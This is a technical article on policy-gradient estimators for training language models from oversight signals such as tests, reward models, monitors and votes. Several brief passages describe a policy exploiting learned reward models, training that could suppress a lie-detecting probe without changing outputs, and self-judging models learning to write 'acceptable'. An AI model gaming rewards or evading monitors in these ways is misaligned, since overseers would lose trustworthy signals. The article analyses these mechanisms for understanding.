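# Which Oversight Signals Policy Gradients Can Optimize

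## How a judgment becomes a gradient

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a judge rates the result, and a training procedure changes the system to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build them first train them to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning and discourage unwanted behaviour.

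Most machine learning works by following a gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each of the model's parameters, how much the result would improve if that parameter rose slightly. A rating such as a failed test has no slope, so policy-gradient methods differentiate the probability of the behaviour instead of the rating.

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the behaviours it may produce. A rollout is one complete sampled behaviour, such as an answer or an agent's whole episode of work. An oversight signal is any judgment of that behaviour, by a person, program or model, that a developer turns into a number for training. The reward is the number that the developer trains the policy to increase on average, and it may combine several oversight signals.

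Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts dates. The policy writes eight versions, and a test suite runs on each. Three pass and get a reward of 1, and five fail and get 0. For each passing version, the training procedure computes the parameter change that would make that exact text slightly more probable. It averages these changes over all eight attempts and takes a small step in that direction. The updated policy then writes eight more versions.

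In that example, a program does the judging. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the checkers that can do this. Human ratings are an alternative, but people are slow. The standard method for learning from human preferences, as *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, therefore replaces them with a reward model, a second network trained to predict what people would prefer.

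AI judges can assess qualities that no program can check. *Thomson* (2026) uses language models to judge the completeness and style of reports, keeps automatic checks for tasks with a definite outcome, and calibrates the judges against experts' preferences. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model answers yes or no to each criterion on a list, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. The paper also tests a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, which takes less compute and gives a probability for each criterion. Developers can also turn a monitor that watches an agent for forbidden actions into a training signal by reducing the reward whenever the monitor flags one.

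The reward can also be a forecast. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a policy to propose experiments. Running every experiment would take too many resources, so the reward is a predictor's estimate of the gain, with occasional real runs to keep the predictor accurate. These signals differ greatly in what they measure and how often they are wrong, but the gradient calculation uses only the final number.

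### The score-function identity

A policy with parameters θ produces the rollout y with probability π(y; θ), and that rollout receives reward r(y). The average reward F(θ) is the sum of π(y; θ) r(y) over every rollout the policy could produce. Training requires its gradient, ∇F(θ), which takes four lines to derive.

(1) F(θ) = Σ π(y; θ) r(y)

(2) ∇F(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y; θ)

(3) ∇π(y; θ) = π(y; θ) ∇log π(y; θ)

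(4) ∇F(θ) = Σ π(y; θ) r(y) ∇log π(y; θ) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y; θ) ]

Line 2 differentiates line 1 term by term. The reward of a given rollout does not depend on the parameters, so it is treated as a constant, and the judgment that produces it needs no derivative. But line 2 is useless in practice. The sum is too large to compute, because an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum is also not an average over the policy's own behaviour, so sampling from the policy cannot estimate it directly.

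Line 3 repairs that. It is the school rule for the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π/π, multiplied through by π. Putting it into line 2 gives line 4, where each term carries the weight π(y; θ), and that weight is simply how often y turns up when the policy runs. So the developer can draw N rollouts and average:

(5) estimate = (1/N) Σ r(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ; θ)

Statisticians call ∇log π(y; θ) the score. It is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of the rollout y, and it is unrelated to the score a judge awards. Line 5 is the score-function estimator, also called the likelihood-ratio method or REINFORCE.

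*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such methods, notes that the likelihood-ratio gradient works with any judge whose output can be evaluated, including discrete functions and black-box simulators. A blog post, Graduate Descent's *The likelihood-ratio gradient*, adds "human annotators or impenetrable perl scripts". The requirements for the policy are stricter, because the developer must be able to sample from it and to differentiate the log-probability of each sample. A language model meets both requirements. It computes a probability for every token it writes, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the logs of those probabilities, and backpropagation differentiates the sum.

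When an agent browses a website, the probability of the whole episode depends on the unknown probabilities of the website's responses, but the policy gradient can be computed without them. Shen and colleagues show that because these probabilities do not depend on θ, their logarithms vanish on differentiation, leaving only the terms for the policy's own actions.

One property of the score does a great deal of work in the theory. Its average under the policy is zero:

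E[∇log π(y; θ)] = Σ π(y; θ) ∇log π(y; θ) = Σ ∇π(y; θ) = ∇ Σ π(y; θ) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities must add up to one, so any change that makes some rollouts more likely makes others less likely, and the changes sum to zero. A judge who gives every rollout the same reward, however high, therefore produces an expected gradient of exactly zero. For the same reason, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the expected gradient, so developers can subtract a number called a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. Mohamed and colleagues express the gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score (the gradient of a rollout's log-probability), which means a signal trains a policy only to the extent that it varies with what the policy might do differently.

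### Bias, variance and signal-to-noise ratio

Line 5 gives a different estimate each time because the rollouts are random. The bias of the estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true gradient. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Line 4 shows that the score-function estimator has no bias under certain conditions. For one parameter and one rollout, its variance is the average of (reward × score)² minus the square of the true gradient.

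Averaging N independent rollouts divides the variance by N and the standard deviation by √N, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts and verdicts. Averaging more rollouts does not change the bias.

The effect of noise in a gradient estimate depends on how large the noise is relative to the true gradient. The signal-to-noise ratio measures this by dividing the size of the true gradient by the standard deviation of its estimate. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines the ratio this way for each parameter and uses it as a proxy for training efficiency, because Roberts and Tedrake found in 2008 that it tracks how well a policy-gradient learner does on a fixed budget of evaluations. *SPEED-RL* (2025), which uses the square of the ratio, explains that as the ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from a single update becomes negligible, even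 though the estimate is right on average. Graduate Descent calls the plain estimator's signal-to-noise ratio "impractical".

### A policy with one logit

A small example shows how these quantities behave. A policy answers a single prompt, and its answer is acceptable with probability p. A single parameter z, the logit, determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so p is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.01 at z = −4.6. The reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one.

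Differentiating log p with respect to z gives a score of 1 − p for the acceptable answer, and differentiating log(1 − p) gives −p for the unacceptable one. The scores average to p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, as they must.

The gradient estimate from a rollout is its score multiplied by its reward. This is 1 − p for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one, whose reward is 0. The expected gradient is therefore p(1 − p), which matches the result of differentiating p directly. The average squared estimate is p(1 − p)², and subtracting the squared mean, p²(1 − p)², gives a variance of p(1 − p)³ for a single rollout with no baseline. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative standard deviation of √((1 − p)/p), and the signal-to-noise ratio is its reciprocal, √(p/(1 − p)).

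| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after an acceptable answer | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Estimate after an unacceptable answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True gradient | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Variance of one estimate | 0.0625 | 0.0097 | 0.00000099 |
| Relative standard deviation | 1 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Rollouts for a 10% relative error | 100 | 9,900 | about 1 |

The last row gives the number of rollouts, 100(1 − p)/p, needed to reduce the standard deviation of the average to a tenth of the true gradient. At p = 0.5 this is 100 rollouts, of which about 50 succeed, and at p = 0.01 it is 9,900, of which about 99 succeed. Hard tasks need more rollouts mainly because successes are rare. If a person needs a minute to judge each rollout, judging 9,900 takes 165 hours. A small gradient is not necessarily a noisy one, since the column for p = 0.99 has the same true gradient as the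 column for p = 0.01 but about a hundredth of the relative noise.

Training does not need 10% accuracy at every step, because the errors of many small steps partly cancel. The figure is better read as a guide to how much data is needed to get a given amount of information.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a language model with a 0/1 reward. The estimate is zero when the model gives a wrong answer, which has probability 1 − p, and disproportionately large when it gives the correct one. The variance is of the order of p(1 − p) times the squared score of the correct answer, or p(1 − p)³ when the score is 1 − p. The paper adds that the model gets no learning signal "most of the time", which is true only if the estimator has no baseline and p is below one half.

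For 0/1 rewards, the one-parameter toy largely carries over to a model with billions of parameters. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines p for a real prompt as the total probability of all correct rollouts. If z is the log-odds of p, the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z, so the toy's expected gradient reappears as a factor in the full gradient. The noise can only get worse, because a real model has many correct rollouts, each with its own score. A lemma in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes this exact by showing that, if only successes earn reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single rollout is at most √p in any direction in parameter space. That ratio divides by the root mean square of the estimate instead of the standard deviation. Under the definition used here, the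 bound becomes √(p/(1 − p)), which is the toy's own value, so the one-logit policy is the best case.

### From reactors and queues to language models

Several groups derived the estimator separately in the 1960s. Mohamed and colleagues credit Miller, who was working on the design of stable nuclear reactors in 1967, and Rubinstein, who was developing optimization by random sampling in 1969. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, add a 1968 paper by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva. They also explain that the score-function method gets the full gradient from a single run, while the crude method changes each parameter in turn and reruns the simulation each time, which is impractical when there are many parameters.

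Operations researchers adopted the method in the 1980s for systems they could simulate but not solve. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, starts with a single-server queue whose manager wants the service rate that minimizes the running cost but has no formula for that cost. The error of Glynn's estimator shrinks as one over the square root of the computing effort, the best rate that random sampling allows. The example in Glynn (1990), *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, is a computer that must divide its jobs between a fast and a slow device. The method's two common names date from this period. Rubinstein and Kreimer used "score function method" in 1983, while Glynn, like Reiman and Weiss, preferred "likelihood ratio", after the ratio between the probabilities of one simulated history under two settings of the parameters.

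*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) brought the method to neural networks and named it REINFORCE, an acronym for the factors in its update rule. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction of increasing expected reward, and extended the proof to episodes in which a single reward arrives at the end. One worked example is a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where a logit controls p. With a constant input of 1, this unit is the policy in the table above. Williams reported that the method is "generally very slow even when it succeeds".

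The methods now used on language models descend from the plain estimator. Shen and colleagues trace the line through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which early work on human preferences relied on, to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts for the same prompt. Both methods limit how far an update can move the policy, so the plain estimator describes their core but not every detail of their updates.

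In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported R1-Zero, a reasoning model that it trained by applying GRPO directly to a base model (one not yet trained with reinforcement learning). According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the only rewards were rule-based checks of accuracy and format. The team didn't use a learned reward model because it had found that the policy may exploit such a model's flaws during large-scale training. For its V4 series, DeepSeek again used GRPO, training separate specialist models for different domains and then merging them into one.

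## What a judgment must satisfy for the estimate to be unbiased

Each of the four lines in the derivation of the score-function estimator rests on an assumption. The assumptions concern the policy's probabilities, whether the judgment itself changes when the policy changes, and whether the developer's goal is an average over single rollouts. None of them requires the judgment to have a derivative. If the judgment itself changes with the policy, or the goal is not an average over single rollouts, the developer needs a different estimator.

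### The verdict must vary with the behaviour

A test suite runs the policy's code, so its result depends on that code. By contrast, a filter that checks only the user's prompt might flag every rollout that follows a question about explosives, whether the policy refuses or complies. All rollouts for that prompt then get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the signal, although the estimate is still unbiased. More generally, Mohamed and colleagues bound the square of the gradient for one parameter by the variance of the reward times the variance of the score.

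### The policy must be able to produce the behaviour

The estimator can only reweight behaviour that the policy samples. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token some positive probability, so it can produce any text within the length limit. Top-p sampling, a common setting, drops the least likely tokens at each step, so any text containing a dropped token has probability zero. The estimate therefore misses the effect of a parameter change that would let the policy sample that token again.

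The failure can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose an agent checks its work for a random time, uniform between 0 and a learned cap of θ minutes, and the overseer's reward equals the minutes spent. The average reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is +1/2. The density is 1/θ and the score is −1/θ, so the estimator averages −1/2. Training would lower the cap although the overseer rewards longer checks. Raising θ makes each permitted time slightly less likely and adds new times just above the old cap. The score reflects only the first effect, because no rollout contains the new times. Mohamed and colleagues use this uniform distribution as their standard counterexample.

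Positive probability is a weak requirement. A behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance meets it, though the policy may never produce that behaviour during training.

### The derivative must pass inside the average

Line 2 of the derivation differentiates the sum term by term. Mohamed and colleagues give three conditions that make this valid: the probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, the reward must have a finite average, and one integrable function must bound the reward times the gradient of the probability at all parameter values. A language model with a length limit and a bounded reward meets these conditions because the sum has finitely many smooth terms.

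The judgment does not have to be continuous. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* requires the probability to be continuous, but not the cost, and Keane (2022), in *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models*, recommends score functions specifically for discontinuous objectives. For example, a rule that fails every answer over 500 words changes abruptly from pass to fail at that limit, but the probability of writing more than 500 words changes smoothly with the policy's parameters.

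Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, does not satisfy the condition. Each answer's probability is either 0 or 1, and as the parameters change, it stays constant until it jumps to the other value.

Unbounded penalties can also prevent an unbiased estimate. Suppose an agent continues a forbidden activity after each step with probability q, and the overseer doubles the penalty at every step. If q is at least one half, the average penalty is infinite, so there is no gradient to estimate. If q is between a quarter and a half, the estimate is unbiased but its variance is infinite. Capping the penalty or the episode length fixes both problems.

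### When the policy helps to produce its own verdict

Line 2 also treated the reward of a given text as a constant. That is right for a fixed test suite. It is wrong for a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates, say, whether the model is lying. After an update, the same text can come with different activations and so a different verdict. Differentiating the product of probability and reward then gives two terms:

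∇E[r(y; θ)] = E[ r(y; θ) ∇log π(y; θ) + ∇r(y; θ) ]

*Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) states the gradient in this form and notes that the second term often drops out because the reward does not depend on the parameters. The first term changes how often the policy writes each text, and the second changes the verdict on texts it already writes. Training code that treats the reward as a plain number computes only the first term, so for the probe its estimate of the gradient of average reward is biased. A developer may well want that bias, because following the second term would adjust the activations until the probe stopped firing, without changing what the model writes.

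How much goes missing depends on the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue rewards that developers compute from the policy alone, with no correct answers to compare against. Several of them pay the policy for confidence, and two simple versions can be worked out exactly:

- If the reward is log π(y; θ), the missing term is the average score, which is zero. The estimator is unbiased, and it lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. (Dividing the log-probability by the length of the text, as some methods do, breaks the cancellation.)
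- If the reward is π(y; θ) itself, the average reward is the sum of the squared probabilities. Its gradient is 2E[π(y; θ) ∇log π(y; θ)], and the estimator returns exactly half of that. The direction is right and the size is wrong.

Either way the policy learns to be more certain, and correctness does not enter the calculation.

Majority voting works similarly. In test-time reinforcement learning, the policy answers an unlabelled question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and rollouts that match it receive a reward. If the one-logit policy from the previous section answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p = 0.4, and three other rollouts vote on the label, the majority is right with probability 0.352. A right answer therefore receives 0.352 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.648.

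| Gradient with respect to the logit | Value |
|---|---|
| Score-function term for agreement with the vote | −0.071 |
| Missing term, from the policy's effect on the vote | −0.069 |
| Full gradient of agreement | −0.140 |
| Gradient of accuracy | +0.240 |

Restoring the missing term would only make the policy's outputs converge faster, in this case on the wrong answer. The choice of objective therefore matters more than the estimator's bias.

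When the policy's favourite answer is wrong, more votes make a wrong label more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote into the chance that a small sample misses the policy's favourite answer and the chance that the favourite is wrong. The first part shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts, but the second does not shrink. With p = 0.4, three voters choose the wrong label 65% of the time, and by the paper's bound 201 voters do so more than 98% of the time. The paper trains on preference pairs instead of using an explicit policy gradient, but this part of its argument concerns only the labels. *CoRE* (2026), which does use GRPO, argues that because the vote is the only supervision, the rule for forming a consensus determines what the policy can learn. He and colleagues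 conclude that all such methods sharpen the policy's initial distribution, which helps when its favourite answers are mostly right and can otherwise end in collapse.

When a network judges its own answers, the developer must choose whether the verdict counts as part of the rollout. Suppose the network writes an answer and then writes "acceptable" or "unacceptable" about it. If the rollout includes the verdict, the verdict's log-probability enters the score, and training directly raises the probability of writing "acceptable". If the rollout excludes the verdict, the gradient estimate omits the effect of parameter changes on the judge's leniency. Each update then improves the answers by the current judge's standards, but it also shifts those standards because the judge uses the same parameters, so the updates together need not increase any fixed objective. Grading with a frozen copy of the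 network removes this dependence but not the copy's errors.

### Goals that are averages over groups of attempts

The estimator raises the average reward of a single rollout, but developers sometimes need only one success among several attempts, as when a coding tool writes ten programs and keeps one that passes the tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1).

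*RSPO* (2025) uses that multiplier to explain how the goal shifts training toward hard prompts. For k = 10, the multiplier is 9.1 at p = 0.01 and falls to 1 near p = 0.23. At p = 0.5, where all ten attempts fail less than 0.1% of the time, it is only 0.02, so these prompts have almost no effect on training.

No fixed reward for single rollouts has pass@k as its average. It is, however, an average over groups of k rollouts, and Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, build an estimator on that fact. For any function f of k rollouts, they multiply f by the sum of the k scores, and the result is unbiased. The function can be the best reward in the group, the correctness of the group's majority answer when the true answer is known, or, for a developer who wants diversity, the number of distinct answers. (Entropy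 is another measure of diversity. It is the average of −log π(y; θ), so the plain estimator handles it without bias, by the cancellation described above.)

Rewarding k rollouts with a single number makes the gradient estimate noisier. Tang and colleagues put its variance at the order of k, whereas averaging over k separately rewarded rollouts gives a variance of the order of 1/k. They reduce the variance by crediting each rollout only with the difference it makes to f. For pass@k with yes-or-no rewards, that difference is zero for every rollout unless exactly one succeeds. With k = 10, exactly one rollout succeeds in 39% of groups when each has a success probability of p = 0.1, and in 1% when p = 0.5.

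Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, get more out of the same verdicts by sampling n rollouts, with n at least k, and averaging over every subset of size k. If c of the n rollouts are right, the weights on the scores are:

right rollout: k/n

wrong rollout: (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A wrong rollout gets some credit because many of the groups that contain it still succeed. In the date-sorting example, three of the eight programs passed. For k = 4, each passing program gets 0.5 and each failing one gets 0.443, a gap of 0.057. If only one had passed, the gap would have been 0.286. Under the ordinary average reward, the gap is 0.125 in both cases. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives an equivalent rule by differentiating pass@k directly, and in that rule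 the weight falls to zero once fewer than k − 1 rollouts fail.

Putting the observed success rate into the formula for the multiplier saves rollouts, but *RSPO* points out that this is biased, because the average of a power generally differs from the power of the average. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer than k rollouts. The average of any function of n yes-or-no verdicts is a polynomial of degree at most n in the true success rate p, and pass@k has degree k. A developer who targets pass@100 therefore needs at least 100 verdicts on every prompt for an unbiased estimate.

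Using the average credit of the other rollouts in a group as a baseline reintroduces bias, because their credits depend on the rollout being scored. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the others' credits as if that rollout had never been sampled. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the variance of the gradient by 77.4% on average compared with a version of Walder and Karkhanis's method. Tang and colleagues tried a correction that takes less computation, subtracting the average over the whole group. They showed that it maximizes a blend of the best reward, with weight (k − 1)/k, and the second best, with weight 1/k.

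Training for pass@k can improve accuracy over multiple attempts while lowering it for single attempts. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for k = 8 instead of k = 1. Pass@16 rose from 42.6% to 48.4%, while pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes such losses to the extra weight on hard prompts. Single-attempt accuracy falls if hard prompts dominate the gradient and updates that help them hurt other prompts.

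*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends the idea to any procedure that turns several samples into one final output. Its exact gradient keeps the score but replaces the reward with a marginal reward, which is how much the system's average reward would rise if the policy produced this rollout slightly more often.

### Worst cases and quantiles

An overseer may care more about the worst 1% of an agent's episodes than about the typical one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward within the worst fraction α of outcomes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a score-function estimator for it. The developer samples N rollouts, sorts them by reward, finds the value q below which the worst fraction α lies, and computes:

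estimate = (1/(αN)) Σ (rᵢ − q) ∇log π(yᵢ; θ), summed over rollouts with rᵢ ≤ q

The developer can subtract any constant from the reward, or none, when estimating the gradient of an ordinary average, but here must subtract q, because the boundary of the worst 1% moves as the policy changes and q accounts for that movement. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which omitting q makes the error arbitrarily large. Even the correct formula has some bias because q is an estimate, but that bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

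With α = 1% and 1,000 rollouts, only the ten worst enter the sum, but finding them requires a verdict on all 1,000. The sum omits the other 990, which include nearly everything the policy did well. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". Their example is a maze with two paths to the exit: a short one, where a guard sometimes demands a heavy payment, and a longer, safe one. In the worst 5% of episodes, the agent mostly meets the guard or fails to reach the exit. A cautious agent should take the safe path, but episodes on that path do not reach the optimizer.

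With yes-or-no verdicts, the tail objective is either flat or a rescaled plain average. If the policy fails more than 1% of the time, the worst 1% of its rollouts all have reward 0. Then q and every term in the sum are 0, and a small improvement leaves the objective unchanged. If the policy fails less than 1% of the time, CVaR equals 1 − (failure rate)/α, so its gradient is 100 times the ordinary gradient of the success rate. A policy is unlikely to leave the flat region by chance. For a policy whose worst 25% of returns are identical, with α = 5% and batches of 400 episodes, Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance of getting a useful gradient within a million updates below one in ten million.

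Quantiles behave similarly. The gradient of a quantile q is −E[ 1(r ≤ q) ∇log π(y; θ) ] divided by the density of rewards at q, where 1(r ≤ q) equals 1 for rollouts at or below the quantile and 0 for the rest. The developer must also estimate that density, but a yes-or-no reward has no density. Its median is 0 when the policy succeeds less than half the time and 1 when it succeeds more than half the time, so the median's gradient is zero in both cases.

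Several methods make use of the discarded rollouts. Greenberg and colleagues begin training with the plain average and gradually lower α. They also sample difficult conditions more often, which requires some control over the environment. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a quantile term that uses all episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) is the simplest method. As Luo and Delage describe it, it caps each episode's total reward at a fixed value. The capped reward is still an ordinary reward for a single rollout, so the plain estimator applies again and uses every episode. The right cap is the α-quantile of the best policy, which the developer does not know before training and has to approximate.

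## Other ways to estimate the gradient, and what each needs from the signal

The score-function estimator needs only one verdict per rollout, however many parameters the policy has, but the developer must be able to differentiate each rollout's log-probability. Operations researchers developed other estimators with different requirements. *Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Fu, 2005) surveys them, assuming that every evaluation of the system takes substantial resources. This assumption fits oversight well when a person or a large model judges each rollout, so the number of verdicts an estimator needs matters as well as its noise.

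### Finite differences

The simplest method changes one parameter slightly and measures the reward again. For parameter i, the developer computes

estimate = [R(θ + c eᵢ) − R(θ − c eᵢ)] / (2c)

Here R is the reward of a rollout sampled at the given parameter values, c is the step, and eᵢ is the vector that changes parameter i alone. With D parameters, this takes 2D evaluations. A one-sided version, which raises each parameter in turn and compares the result with the unchanged policy, takes D + 1. For a model with 4 billion parameters, either version needs billions of rollouts per update. But the signal only has to be a number, and the method does not use the policy's probabilities.

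The difficulty is choosing c. A large step measures the average slope over a wide interval instead of the slope at θ, while a small step divides the noise in two rewards by a small number. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bias proportional to c² and, for independent rollouts, a variance proportional to 1/c². Fu warns that a small enough step can even give the wrong sign. With n pairs of rollouts, the mean squared error is roughly

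A c⁴ + B/(n c²)

for some constants A and B. It is smallest when c shrinks as n^(−1/6), and the typical error then shrinks as n^(−1/3). An unbiased estimator with finite variance achieves n^(−1/2). *Convergence Rates of Finite-Difference Sensitivity Estimates for Stochastic Systems* derives the optimal step for independent runs. Fu gives the same two exponents for optimization algorithms that use these estimates.

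With common random numbers, the developer simulates both parameter settings using the same random draws. In a queue, for example, the same customers arrive at the same times in both simulations. Much of the noise then cancels in the subtraction. *On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators* proves that this restores the n^(−1/2) rate if c shrinks fast enough and the system meets the usual conditions for a pathwise derivative (explained below). In essence, those conditions require a small change in a parameter to produce a small change in the reward.

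A yes-or-no verdict does not meet that condition. With common random numbers, a small step usually leaves the verdict unchanged but flips it with a probability proportional to c. The variance is then proportional to 1/c, and the best achievable rate is n^(−2/5). *Asymptotic properties of Monte Carlo estimators of derivatives* likewise finds that for discontinuous payoffs, finite differences converge more slowly than an estimator that generalizes the likelihood ratio.

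| Estimator | Typical error | Increase in rollouts that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences, independent rollouts | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Two-sided differences, independent rollouts | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Two-sided differences, common random numbers, yes-or-no reward | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| Two-sided differences, common random numbers, smooth reward | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
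| Unbiased estimator | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Fu adds that reusing a random seed is typically not enough, because the two runs must also stay synchronized. This is hard with language models because if a parameter change alters one early token, the later random draws apply to different sentences and their noise no longer cancels.

### Simultaneous perturbation

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the parameters at once. The developer draws a random sign Δᵢ, +1 or −1, for every parameter, measures the reward at two points, and computes

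estimate for parameter i = [R(θ + cΔ) − R(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

The estimates for all parameters use the same difference in reward, so two evaluations are enough for any D. For small c, the average difference divided by 2c is the sum of gⱼΔⱼ over all parameters, where gⱼ is the true slope for parameter j. Dividing by Δᵢ leaves gᵢ plus a term for every other parameter. Those extra terms average to zero because the signs are independent, so the only bias comes from the step size.

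SPSA's random perturbations add noise even when the verdicts are perfectly reliable. Summed over all D parameters, the extra variance is (D − 1) times the squared length of the gradient. A single SPSA estimate for a large model is therefore almost entirely noise, and the method depends on many small updates to average it out. For this reason, Fu considers SPSA suited to optimization but of limited use for measuring a particular gradient.

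The formula also rules out Gaussian perturbations, because it divides by each perturbation Δᵢ and some would be close to zero. A variant that Fu calls the random directions estimator multiplies by Δᵢ instead, which allows Gaussian noise. Evolution strategies also multiply by the perturbation.

### Pathwise derivatives

If the developer can differentiate the judgment itself, the chain rule gives the gradient directly. Suppose the policy produces its behaviour as x = g(ε, θ), where ε is a random draw whose distribution does not depend on the parameters. Then

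∇F(θ) = E[ ∇ₓr(x) ∇_θ g(ε, θ) ]

Infinitesimal perturbation analysis, as operations researchers call it, is known in machine learning as the reparameterization trick. It estimates the gradient for all D parameters from one rollout, with no step size to choose. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the reward's steepest slope sets an upper bound on the variance, regardless of the number of parameters.

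The method works well for the agent from the previous section, which checks its work for a random time between 0 and θ minutes. The checking time is θU, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. If the reward equals the minutes spent, its derivative with respect to θ is U, which averages to the correct value of 1/2, whereas the score-function estimator gave −1/2.

The pathwise method requires a reward that is continuous in the behaviour and has a usable derivative, which excludes unit tests and most rules. The behaviour must also change smoothly with the parameters. Sampled tokens do not change smoothly, so the method cannot be applied directly to sampled text, even with a differentiable reward model.

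### One yes-or-no verdict under three methods

The one-logit policy illustrates the failure. At p = 0.5, its true gradient is 0.25. To sample an answer, a computer draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns an acceptable answer if U is at most p. With U fixed, a tiny change in the logit leaves the verdict the same unless U equals p exactly, so the pathwise derivative is zero with probability one. The true gradient comes entirely from draws near p, whose verdicts flip when the logit moves by a finite amount. Fu reaches the same conclusion for the same kind of two-valued variable.

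Finite differences detect those flips, at the price of choosing a step. The score-function estimator needs no step and stays unbiased.

| Method, using two rollouts | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Finite difference, c = 1 | 0.231 | 0.098 |
| Finite difference, c = 0.1 | 0.2498 | 12.5 |
| Finite difference, c = 0.1, common random numbers | 0.2498 | 1.2 |
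| Score function | 0.25 | 0.031 |

With 10,000 pairs of independent rollouts, the best step is about 0.5, and the typical error is 3.4% of the true gradient. The score-function estimator has a typical error of 0.7% with the same 20,000 verdicts.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared pathwise and score-function gradients in robotics simulators with differentiable physics. Collisions create jumps in the reward, as when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. In the paper's simplest example, the reward is 1 if a parameter plus Gaussian noise is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Every pathwise sample is zero, so the gradient estimate is wrong even though its measured variance is zero. Suh and colleagues therefore warn against choosing between the two estimators by measured variance alone.

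Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator unbiased in theory but may not help in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide and at the centre of noise with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of batches of 1,000 samples contain no sample on the ramp and give a gradient of zero. The remaining batches give at least 2.5 times the true value. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" and found that it could lead training to a different local optimum. They proposed a weighted mixture of the two estimators, with a constraint on its accuracy.

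### Measure-valued derivatives

A measure-valued derivative, also called a weak derivative, needs no derivative of the reward. When a parameter rises, some behaviours become more likely and others less likely, by equal total amounts. Rescaling the increases and the decreases turns each into a probability distribution, written + and −, which gives

∂F/∂θᵢ = kᵢ (E⁺[r] − E⁻[r])

The developer samples one behaviour from each distribution, subtracts the − reward from the + reward, and multiplies the difference by the constant kᵢ. For the one-logit policy, the + distribution always gives the acceptable answer and the − distribution the unacceptable one, and k is p(1 − p). The estimate from two verdicts is then exactly 0.25, with no variance.

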